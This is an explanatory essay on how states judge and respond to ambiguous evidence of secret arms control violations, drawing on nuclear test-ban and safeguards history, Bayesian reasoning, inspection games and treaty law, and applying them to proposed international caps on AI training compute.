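# Ambiguous evidence of covert treaty violation, and how states respond to it

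## What separates open withdrawal from suspected cheating?

In an arms control agreement, states that do not trust one another each give up a weapon, or a step toward one, on condition that the others do the same. Each state therefore needs some way to tell whether the others are complying. A government that no longer wants to comply can either leave the agreement openly or stay in, claim to comply, and cheat. If it leaves openly, the other states know what happened and only have to decide how to respond. If they suspect it of cheating, they first have to work out whether it did, possibly from no more than a satellite photograph or a defector's story.

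Governments have faced that problem for decades over nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, and may come to face it over artificial intelligence too. Several groups of researchers have drafted international limits on the training of AI systems, and a state that accepted such a limit would want to know that its rivals were not training in secret.

### What a compute cap would limit

In AI, "compute" means the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much compute anyone may use to train an AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out an early version, a draft treaty built around a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed threshold.

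A later and much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is below what developers have already used. The draft would also require any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip).

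The drafters care about danger and use FLOP as a stand-in for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats large training runs as a "rough proxy" for dangerous development, because nobody yet knows how to sort future AI work into safe and unsafe. Chips are also practical to count because they are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

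A state might want such a cap to prevent AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which Scher and colleagues fear would escape human control and might cause human extinction. They expect that governments unmoved by this could still want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or a threat to nuclear deterrence. But stopping alone is unattractive, since by their estimate the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. States would be tempted to cheat on a joint pause for a similar reason, because whoever builds a more capable system gets most of the gains while everybody shares the catastrophic risk.

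In late 2026 no international compute cap is in force. Detailed drafts exist, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is lacking. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI risk and have agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), but they have not agreed on any limit to development. That November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). Since nobody can yet cheat on a compute cap, the relevant experience comes from older agreements, especially nuclear ones.

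### Breakout and sneakout

These terms also appear in nuclear policy. During the talks on Iran's programme, Reuters (2014) described the fear of Iran "breaking out", or suddenly showing that it could explode a bomb. A rival fear was of a "sneak-out", in which Iran would build a uranium enrichment plant without the inspectors' knowledge. Nuclear specialists usually measure breakout as a length of time. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute paper by a former senior safeguards official, defines it as the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, about 27 kilograms.

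However, "breakout" is sometimes used for secret violations too. Another Washington Institute paper calls the secret route a "clandestine breakout", and *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), discusses deterring a breakout in which the advance is secret. It is clearer to use "breakout" for violating or leaving an agreement openly and racing to gain an advantage before others can react, and "sneakout" for violating it in secret while claiming to comply.

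Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, argued that sneakout was the danger to plan for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had by then found six countries in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities that they were obliged to report, and none had brazenly tried to divert declared material that inspectors were monitoring. This suggests that states under inspection cheat where inspectors aren't looking, but the list includes only states that were caught, so it does not show how often secret programmes succeed.

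The IAEA, the nuclear watchdog of the United Nations system, uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Acton judged that they would very probably notice if Iran removed even a small quantity of enriched uranium from a declared site, whereas a secret enrichment plant is harder to detect. In the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's clandestine programme, governments developed a more intrusive arrangement, the Additional Protocol, to make such secret activity easier to detect. All these checks depend on access, and in February 2026 the Associated Press (2026) reported that Iran had kept inspectors out of the nuclear facilities bombed the previous June, and that the agency could not verify the size of the uranium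 stockpile there or whether enrichment had stopped.

### An exit by the rules

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a particularly orderly example of open withdrawal. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Boese (2002) explains in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* that the treaty rested on the premise that a shield on one side would lead the other to build more missiles to get through it, in a cycle that would continue indefinitely. Either party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests", but it had to give six months' notice and state what those events were.

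President George W. Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001. The diplomatic note, which the Arms Control Association reprinted in *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and groups. It contained no charge that Russia had cheated. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, acknowledged the same day that the treaty allowed withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. He called the decision a mistake but said it was neither a surprise nor a threat to Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Two days later the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency was in Alaska for a ceremony marking the start of work on interceptor silos.

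This case was hardly breakout in the full sense, in which a state races to get ahead before others can respond. A state in a hurry could skip the notice, or give notice and start work the same day. The case is still a useful comparison because nearly everything that is uncertain when a state is suspected of cheating was clear here from the start.

### Certainty

Moscow knew that the United States was leaving. Even in a hostile breakout, other states know that a state is leaving, though they may not know how far it has got. According to the Washington Institute paper, the world would know almost immediately if Iran tried to break out at its declared sites, but Tehran would probably block access to any undeclared facilities involved, leaving outsiders to guess at its progress towards a bomb.

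With sneakout, a government must first guess whether a violation has happened at all. It can find cheating where there was none (a false positive) or miss cheating that did take place (a false negative). With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it treats every odd building as a violation, it will accuse innocent states, and if it waits for a confession, it will miss nearly all violators.

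Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. An analyst looking for a smaller hidden data centre has to choose among many ordinary buildings.

Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for a state's own monitoring from outside another's territory, such as by satellites or by seismic sensors that detect underground explosions. The ABM Treaty barred each party from interfering with this monitoring or using "deliberate concealment measures" to impede it. But the same article did not require either party to change its existing construction and assembly practices. A roof over a building site might therefore be prohibited concealment or a long-standing construction practice.

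### Time

Six months' notice was generous for missile defence. On the day the withdrawal took effect, Senator Jack Reed objected that the technologies which would have violated the treaty were "mere concepts that are years away", and the Pentagon planned to have six silos by September 2004, so Russia could wait. An open exit gives less warning when the departing state can quickly turn its freedom into an advantage, as it might with AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the notice period as 12 months. The departing state would have to cooperate during that time while the others made sure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, so the notice period helps only if that state honours it.

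A state that violates a treaty secretly gives no notice, so the other parties may not find out until years after the violation began. Iran acquired centrifuge technology from an illicit supply network in the 1980s and 1990s. By the time its programme became public in August 2002, Acton writes, Iran was running one secret facility in Tehran and building two more at Natanz.

Gan has tried to model the AI version of this. Two countries pause development, one of them six months behind the other, and both keep adding chips during the pause. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited until month 24, it would have far more chips and would need only 5.74 months. The leader's window for responding is this catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation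 can no longer be sustained once the window falls below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause, because by then the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

The results are less precise than their decimals suggest, because Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario and the payoffs to each country are assumptions. The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates. The longer chips accumulate, the less time other countries have to respond to a secret advance. This effect depends on the accumulation, so a treaty that froze the stock of hardware as well as training would remove most of it. Any weeks that governments spent arguing about ambiguous evidence would further reduce the time left to respond.

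### Proof

A state that withdraws from a treaty provides the evidence itself. The American note was enough to show that the United States was leaving, and the reasons it gave did not have to persuade Russia, because the right to withdraw depended on the withdrawing party's own decision.

When cheating is only suspected, the accuser has to show that a violation happened, in a place it may be unable to enter and against the other government's denials. Its evidence is often intelligence that it would rather not publish. Under the ABM Treaty, the parties were to use the Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". They were to provide information there "on a voluntary basis", so a party could decline to explain a radar that puzzled the other.

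A treaty can shift some of this burden to a facility's operator. In MIRI's version of a compute cap, a monitored facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing. This works for declared sites, but somebody still has to show that an undeclared site exists.

### Allies

People can still disagree about whether an open withdrawal was wise. Alexei Arbatov, a senior member of the Russian parliament's defence committee, called the American withdrawal an "extremely negative event of historical scale", while Senator Jon Kyl celebrated it. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued Bush, arguing that a president could not withdraw from a treaty on his own authority. In Boese's account, these disputes were about policy and constitutional law, not about whether the United States had withdrawn.

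Allies who hear an accusation of secret cheating have to agree that it happened before they can agree on a response. They may not all see the same intelligence, and those that trade heavily with the accused state have a reason to judge it weak. They can also cite the American case against Iraq in 2003, which turned out to be wrong, as a precedent for asking for more evidence.

They may then disagree about attribution, or who carried out an act and on whose orders. A state can disown a training run more easily than an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Chinese entities can rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A forbidden run could take place in one country on behalf of a company from another, with or without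 either government's knowledge. An ally could accept every measurement of such a run and still refuse to punish the state the accuser named.

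## How likely is it that a warning sign means cheating?

Suppose a satellite photographs an unexplained building with heavy power lines in a state that has promised not to enrich uranium. An official wants to know how likely it is, given the photograph, that the state is cheating. Analysts can more easily estimate how often a cheating state would put up such a building, and how often an innocent one would. Bayes' rule combines those estimates with a base rate, which is how common cheating is before considering any particular evidence, to give the probability the official wants.

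The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the state is cheating, divided by the chance of seeing it if the state is innocent. Suppose the prior probability of cheating is 5%, and the indicator appears in 80% of violations and 10% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is then 8, so seeing the indicator raises the odds of cheating from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such cases, 50 are violations and 950 are innocent. The indicator appears in 40 of the violations and 95 of the innocent cases, so 40 of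 the 135 cases that show it are violations.

### A second report

A second, independent indicator of the same quality raises the odds by another factor of 8, to 64 to 19, or a probability of about 77%. "Independent" here means that among cheating states, the first indicator doesn't make the second any more likely, and that the same is true among innocent states.

If a defector tells his story to two intelligence services, the second report adds no evidence, because the second service would have heard the story whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio of the second report is 1, and the probability stays at 30%. An analyst who mistook it for the report of a new witness would raise the probability to 77%. This error is a danger in any case that relies repeatedly on a single source, as the American case against Iraq did.

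Most real indicators are only partly independent of each other. Two agencies may have different photographs of the same building but make the same assumptions about what such buildings are for. If the probability of a violation is 30% after the first indicator, and the second then appears in 90% of violations and 60% of innocent cases, the second has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the probability to 39%.

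The starting point matters as much as the evidence. With the same indicators, each appearing in 80% of violations and 10% of innocent cases, the results are:

| Probability of cheating beforehand | After one indicator | After two independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% |

Two allies could therefore look at one photograph, agree on what it shows, and put the probability of cheating at 7% and 67% without either reasoning incorrectly. There is no agreed way to choose the prior, and it cannot be derived from the IAEA's list of six known violators. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and mentions that experts overestimated the chances that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003. An agency can at least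 report its prior separately from the strength of the new evidence, so that others can substitute their own prior.

### A thousand sites

A monitoring agency usually watches many sites. Suppose it watches 1,000, one of which is violating the agreement, with a method that detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm at only 1% of innocent sites. It should expect about ten false alarms and at most one real alarm. Any given alarm therefore has about an 8% chance of coming from the violator.

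This detector is good, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but innocent sites are so common that most of its warnings are false alarms. If a flagged site also failed a second, independent check of the same quality, the probability of cheating would rise to about 89%, although requiring both failures would cut the detection rate to 81%. The probability also depends on how analysts found the site. If they search a thousand buildings and present only the strangest one, the right prior for that building is closer to one in a thousand than to the 5% they might assign to the country as a whole.

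### The 150-kiloton dispute

These calculations assume that analysts know how often an innocent state would produce the warning sign. American analysts got this badly wrong under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 and began to observe in 1976. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

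According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), seismologists estimated the yield of a nuclear test by measuring the magnitude of the waves that reached stations around the world and converting it with a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger signal than an American one of the same size, and without a correction the formula overestimated its yield.

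The United States already had evidence that the Nevada formula could overestimate the size of explosions elsewhere. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. Nevertheless, when the treaty limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

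The panel's caution was in effect a policy decision about which error was worse, hidden in a technical constant. Taking more measurements could not have fixed the problem. A 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, distinguished between random error, which varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, and systematic error, which is the same every time. Averaging many readings reduces random error but does not remove the systematic error caused by a wrong correction. Two hundred tests run through the same formula all shared any error in it, so in this respect they were not independent evidence.

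Even a perfect correction would have left some tests apparently over the limit, because about half of all explosions at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found that all these estimates were within the range expected if both countries were complying.

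Some officials also treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But the instruments would have been equally imprecise if every Soviet test had been legal, so their imprecision had a likelihood ratio of 1. Officials also described a "factor of two" uncertainty as though it were room to cheat, although a cheater could not choose which way the error would go. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring at or below 150 kilotons, and about the same chance of measuring above 600.

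The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the alleged Soviet violations as real, and as a warning against signing agreements without ironclad verification. Van der Vink and Paine were hardly neutral either, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic monitoring in the Soviet Union. They accused the Reagan and Bush administrations of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Their argument about geology is separate from that accusation, and Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) also blamed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating on the neglect of geological differences.

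Settling the matter required measuring an explosion of known size at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, which the Senate was withholding partly because of doubts about the yield estimates. In August and September 1988, without waiting for ratification, the two governments held a joint experiment in which each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The Americans used CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole.

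CORRTEX measured the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which taken literally meant that the United States had exceeded the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, a kind of instrument the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, within the limit. The State Department said that the test had complied, which was consistent with CORRTEX's error margin of about 30%.

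The experiment let each side calibrate its estimates against an explosion on the other's territory. In February 1990 the US compliance report dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented to ratification that September, after the two countries had agreed on new verification procedures. The US government would not release the Soviet calibration data, so outside scientists had to rely on yields published in a Soviet journal. For four explosions, measurements from Norway agreed with the published yields to within about 30%.

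### The Kara Sea, August 1997

In the Kara Sea case, the instruments worked well, but analysts made mistakes when they combined the readings with other evidence. On 16 August 1997 seismometers picked up a small disturbance near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, and had not tested since 1990.

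The CIA already had reasons to be suspicious. According to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), Russia's atomic energy minister had recently visited the site, and satellites had photographed crews lowering equipment into the ground with diagnostic cables attached. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier test preparations. The disturbance also came close to 5 a.m. local time, and Russian tests had tended to start on the hour.

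About an hour after the event, computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia had placed it more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya and ruled out the test site. Two days later an American intelligence committee reviewed data from the same network, discarded the readings from Russia and Sweden as poorly calibrated, and concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. But the alert sent to policymakers placed the event definitely at the test site and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old Russian nuclear test.

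American diplomats complained in Washington and Moscow, and on 27 August the US government spoke publicly of a seismic event "with explosive characteristics". Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. By then Norwegian scientists had already told the Pentagon that the event was offshore. Ringdal (1997), a Norwegian analysis, placed it at least 100 kilometres from the test site but judged the available data insufficient to determine its depth.

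In early September, the intelligence committee accepted that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity on the islands. The CIA announced only in November that it was not a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Even then, the CIA's outside panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. Many seismologists thought this too cautious. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a study of recordings from two Arctic stations, classed it as an earthquake based on its location and the shape of its waves.

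The analysts were right to think a test more likely when they saw the preparations, but wrong to infer the event's location from that expectation. A tremor at the test site at the usual hour, during apparent test preparations, would have been strong evidence of a test, but this one was 130 kilometres away under the sea and had little to do with the preparations. The preparations were also weaker evidence than they looked, because Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments at the site that, by its own account, involved no nuclear fission. The United States had done similar experiments in Nevada that summer.

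Coincidences of this kind will recur. According to Smith, the planned global monitoring network would have to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If analysts misread one in a thousand as a possible nuclear test, they would raise 20 false suspicions a year, and some of those disturbances would occur near a test site on a busy day.

### The threshold for acting

A probability does not tell a government what to do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the state is cheating, *F* the cost of acting against an innocent state, and *M* the cost of missing a real violation. A government that acts risks an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, while one that does nothing risks *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

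*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should act when cheating is more likely than not. If missing a violation would be nine times worse than acting against an innocent state, the threshold falls to 10%, and the single indicator that produced a probability of 30% is enough to justify acting, even though the accused state is probably innocent. If missing a violation would be 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%, so a prior of 5% exceeds it before the government has seen any evidence.

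This is why a government that fears a catastrophic violation produces more false positives. It acts on the same evidence that it would otherwise have dismissed. In the example with a thousand sites, each alarm had an 8% chance of being real. A government with a threshold of 50% would ignore all eleven or so alarms, while one with a threshold of 1% would act on them all, at least ten times wrongly. The formula would still justify acting on every alarm if the government had correctly estimated the harm from each kind of error.

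Those estimates deserve as much suspicion as the evidence. Anyone who treats a missed violation as infinitely bad can justify attacking any state. Wrongful action can also be catastrophic, especially when the accused state has nuclear weapons, in which case *F* rises along with *M*. The formula also assumes that acting against a real violator causes no losses and always works. If acting causes a loss *C* whether the target is guilty or innocent, the threshold becomes *C* / *M*, and if the action might fail, the threshold is higher still.

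The probability of cheating needed to justify a response also depends on the response. Asking for an explanation does little harm, so a probability of 8% may easily justify it. The same probability would justify an air strike only if missing the violation would do at least twelve times as much harm as the strike. A government that can wait for a second check may not have to decide on such weak evidence.

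### Inspecting an opponent who adapts

A government that is thinking of cheating will look at how inspectors work and adjust, which the fixed base rate used so far in this section ignores. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. Von Stengel (2014) describes an inspector with limited resources who checks whether another party is keeping to legal obligations that it has an incentive to violate.

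In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied how to spread a few inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a test ban. A version with two events and one inspection can be solved by hand. Suppose a state gains 1 if it violates undetected, loses 1 if an inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. It may violate at either event, and after the first it knows whether the inspector has used the inspection.

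An inspector who can check only one of two events has to be unpredictable, because a state that knew which event would be checked could cheat at the other. Let *q* be the probability of inspecting the first event. A state that violates at the first event can expect a gain of 1 − 2*q*. A state that waits can expect *q*, since it can violate safely if the inspection has been used and will comply otherwise. The inspector does best by making these equal, which gives *q* = 1/3, and the state can then expect to gain 1/3 whether it violates at the first event or waits. Raising the penalty for being caught from 1 to 8 would reduce that gain to 1/10, but no penalty would bring it to zero.

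Inspectors in that game never make mistakes. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which an inspector must decide from uncertain data whether the other side behaved legally. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), when timing does not matter, the inspector's best test can be worked out from just the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed violation.

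False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the reward for complying. Suppose a state gains 3 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from any alarm, true or false. With no false alarms, inspectors can deter the state by detecting 75% of violations. If they also raise an alarm in 20% of innocent cases, complying becomes less attractive, and inspectors must detect 80% of violations to deter it. A more sensitive alarm therefore improves deterrence only if the extra detection outweighs the effect of the extra false alarms. The inspector should look for the lowest false-alarm rate that still makes cheating unattractive, which can be quite different from the setting that catches the most cheaters.

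If inspections deter all cheating, every alarm is false. But an inspector who ignored alarms because of this base rate would make cheating attractive again. Inspectors therefore have to commit themselves to following up alarms that they expect to be false. This fits the inspector's priorities in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), which are first to deter illegal activity and, failing that, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

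The formulas depend on the other side's payoffs, which real inspectors do not know. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a government with little insight into how its rival weighs risks may insist on more verification than it needs to deter cheating. In the formulas, that means a higher detection target and usually more false alarms.

### Attacking without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) applies similar reasoning to preventive war, in which one state attacks another to stop it from becoming stronger. Earlier theories held that a large and rapid shift in power was enough to cause such a war, and they treated the shift as something that simply happens, for instance through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro object that most such shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses to make and can be deterred from making.

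In their model, there is peace if the rival can see the investment perfectly. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, an earlier abstract by Monteiro, explains that a state does not make an investment large enough to shift the balance because it knows this would provoke a preventive war. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme.

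In a simplified case, neither side can settle on a predictable policy. If the rival never attacked without proof, the state would arm in secret. If the state always armed in secret, the rival would attack even with no evidence, and arming would be pointless. If the state then never armed, the rival would have no reason to attack. So both sides have to be unpredictable, and the state arms just often enough that the rival is indifferent between attacking and waiting. By the earlier threshold, this happens when the probability of a hidden programme equals *C* / *M*, the cost of the war divided by the cost of letting the programme succeed. If a war would cost a tenth as much as a successful programme, that probability is 10%, and nine out of ten attacks made without proof would hit a state that had no programme. A less costly and more effective strike lowers the probability further, so a larger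 share of attacks would hit innocent states.

It is uncertain how often governments would really behave like this. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models overpredict war when they assume that states know and anticipate shifts in power, because real states have to estimate such shifts from past and present capabilities. That paper deals with uncertainty about how strong the other side will become, whereas Debs and Monteiro deal with uncertainty about a programme that may be hidden. Still, in Debs and Monteiro's model, an innocent state's honest denial helps little, since a state that was secretly arming would deny it too. Making its innocence visible would help, because war becomes possible in the model only when an investment can stay hidden.

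## When does a suspected violation count as a breach in law?

A government might reasonably act on a 30% chance that a rival is cheating, but in law the rival either violated the treaty or did not. What other states may lawfully do often depends on which is true. The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how treaties begin, operate and end. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states regardless of what they have signed.

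### Material breach

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend or end a treaty in response to a "material breach" by another party. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a provision that is essential to achieving the treaty's "object or purpose". The term "material breach" also appears outside treaty law, notably in Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq.

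The definition of a material breach depends on how important the violated provision is and does not mention the size of the violation. A state that files an annual declaration a week late has broken its treaty, but probably not materially. Hiding one missile of a type the treaty bans violates an essential provision, even if it does not affect anyone's security. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is a material breach, and some would require a significant violation.

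If one party to a two-party treaty, such as the ABM Treaty, commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. When there are more parties, the others can suspend or terminate the treaty only if they all agree. A party specially affected by the breach may act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may also suspend its own obligations towards everyone if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party".

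That last clause suits arms control. Suppose ten states cap AI training and one secretly exceeds the cap. Another party could not usefully suspend the cap towards the violator alone, because training a larger model would also break its promise to the other eight. It must either suspend the cap towards everyone or stay bound while the violator pulls ahead. But each state that suspends the cap also frees itself from its promise to states that have complied, so a single mistaken finding of breach could cause the whole agreement to collapse.

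Suspension is meant to be temporary, and the Convention requires the parties not to obstruct the treaty's return to operation. Restoring a cap on AI is harder than restoring, say, inspections, because a state that trained a far more capable model during the suspension would still have it when the cap resumed.

### Notice and objection

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to stop complying with a treaty because of another party's breach must first notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency", and may go ahead if no party objects.

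A state that denies cheating will object. The parties must then look for a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration. If they have not found one after 12 months, any of them may start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General, and the conciliators have up to another year to issue a non-binding report. A dispute that went through every stage could last more than two years, while the leading country in Li Gan's model of an AI pause had at most a year to respond to cheating.

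The Vienna Convention does not define "special urgency" or state plainly whether a party may suspend a treaty while an objection is pending. A treaty can avoid these problems by setting its own procedure for breaches, which Article 60 allows. It can also include a withdrawal clause like that of the ABM Treaty, which required no proof of wrongdoing. A government that suspects cheating may find it easier to leave under such a clause than to establish a breach.

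### Countermeasures

A state that wants to keep the treaty can instead take countermeasures, which means temporarily breaking one of its own obligations to the violator to make it comply. It might freeze the violator's assets or suspend a trade agreement. *Countermeasures*, a commentary by the International Law Commission (a UN body that drafts and codifies international law), sets out the limits. Countermeasures must be proportionate, may not involve force, and must be reversible as far as possible. A state may not direct them at third countries or use them as punishment. Before taking them, it must demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

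There also has to be an actual violation. According to the commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may be responsible for wrongful conduct if the assessment is incorrect. If a government suspends a trade agreement because it is 77% sure its partner is cheating, and the partner is innocent, the government has broken the law. In the earlier formula for when to act, this liability adds to *F*, the harm from acting against an innocent state.

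Governments can avoid this risk by choosing responses that break no obligation. Lawyers call these acts retorsion, and they include withdrawing voluntary aid, limiting diplomatic contacts and imposing an embargo that no agreement forbids. A state can take them even if the other state has committed no breach. A government that suspected another state of secret AI training could stop selling it chips based only on a rumour, provided it had never promised to sell them.

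### When inspectors cannot verify

The nuclear system has a separate procedure because suspending safeguards on a state suspected of diverting uranium would remove inspectors from the place where they were most needed. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report noncompliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board must call on the state to remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for that report. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025 but voted to send the matter to the Security Council only in September 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

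Proving that a state diverted nuclear material may be impossible, so the IAEA's Board can make the same reports as it would for a proven diversion if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This rule is in paragraph 19 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the standard text for safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

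A state that blocks inspectors' access makes diversion harder to prove but a paragraph 19 finding easier. To find diversion, the IAEA Board has to establish what the state did with its nuclear material, while under paragraph 19 it has to establish only what inspectors were able to check. Suppose a state refuses to let them into a building. It might be hiding a centrifuge hall, or a conventional missile factory that it is entitled to keep secret. If a cheating state would be twice as likely to refuse as an innocent one, the refusal raises a 5% probability of cheating to only about 10%. Yet the same refusal may be nearly conclusive evidence that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted.

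Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, relies on a history of the negotiations by American participants, in which the drafters doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act when suspicion remained. They also wanted to protect states from accusations over trivial matters. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the safeguards already provide, and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. But the standard agreement excludes paragraph 19 findings from arbitration, even if the state thinks the Board was unfair.

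Read literally, paragraph 19 could apply to almost any large country, since no inspector can rule out every hidden workshop. Carlson argues that when the Board does not know what material was for, it may infer diversion only if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not. However, he thinks a state's refusal to cooperate is sufficient for a noncompliance finding without any conclusion about diversion.

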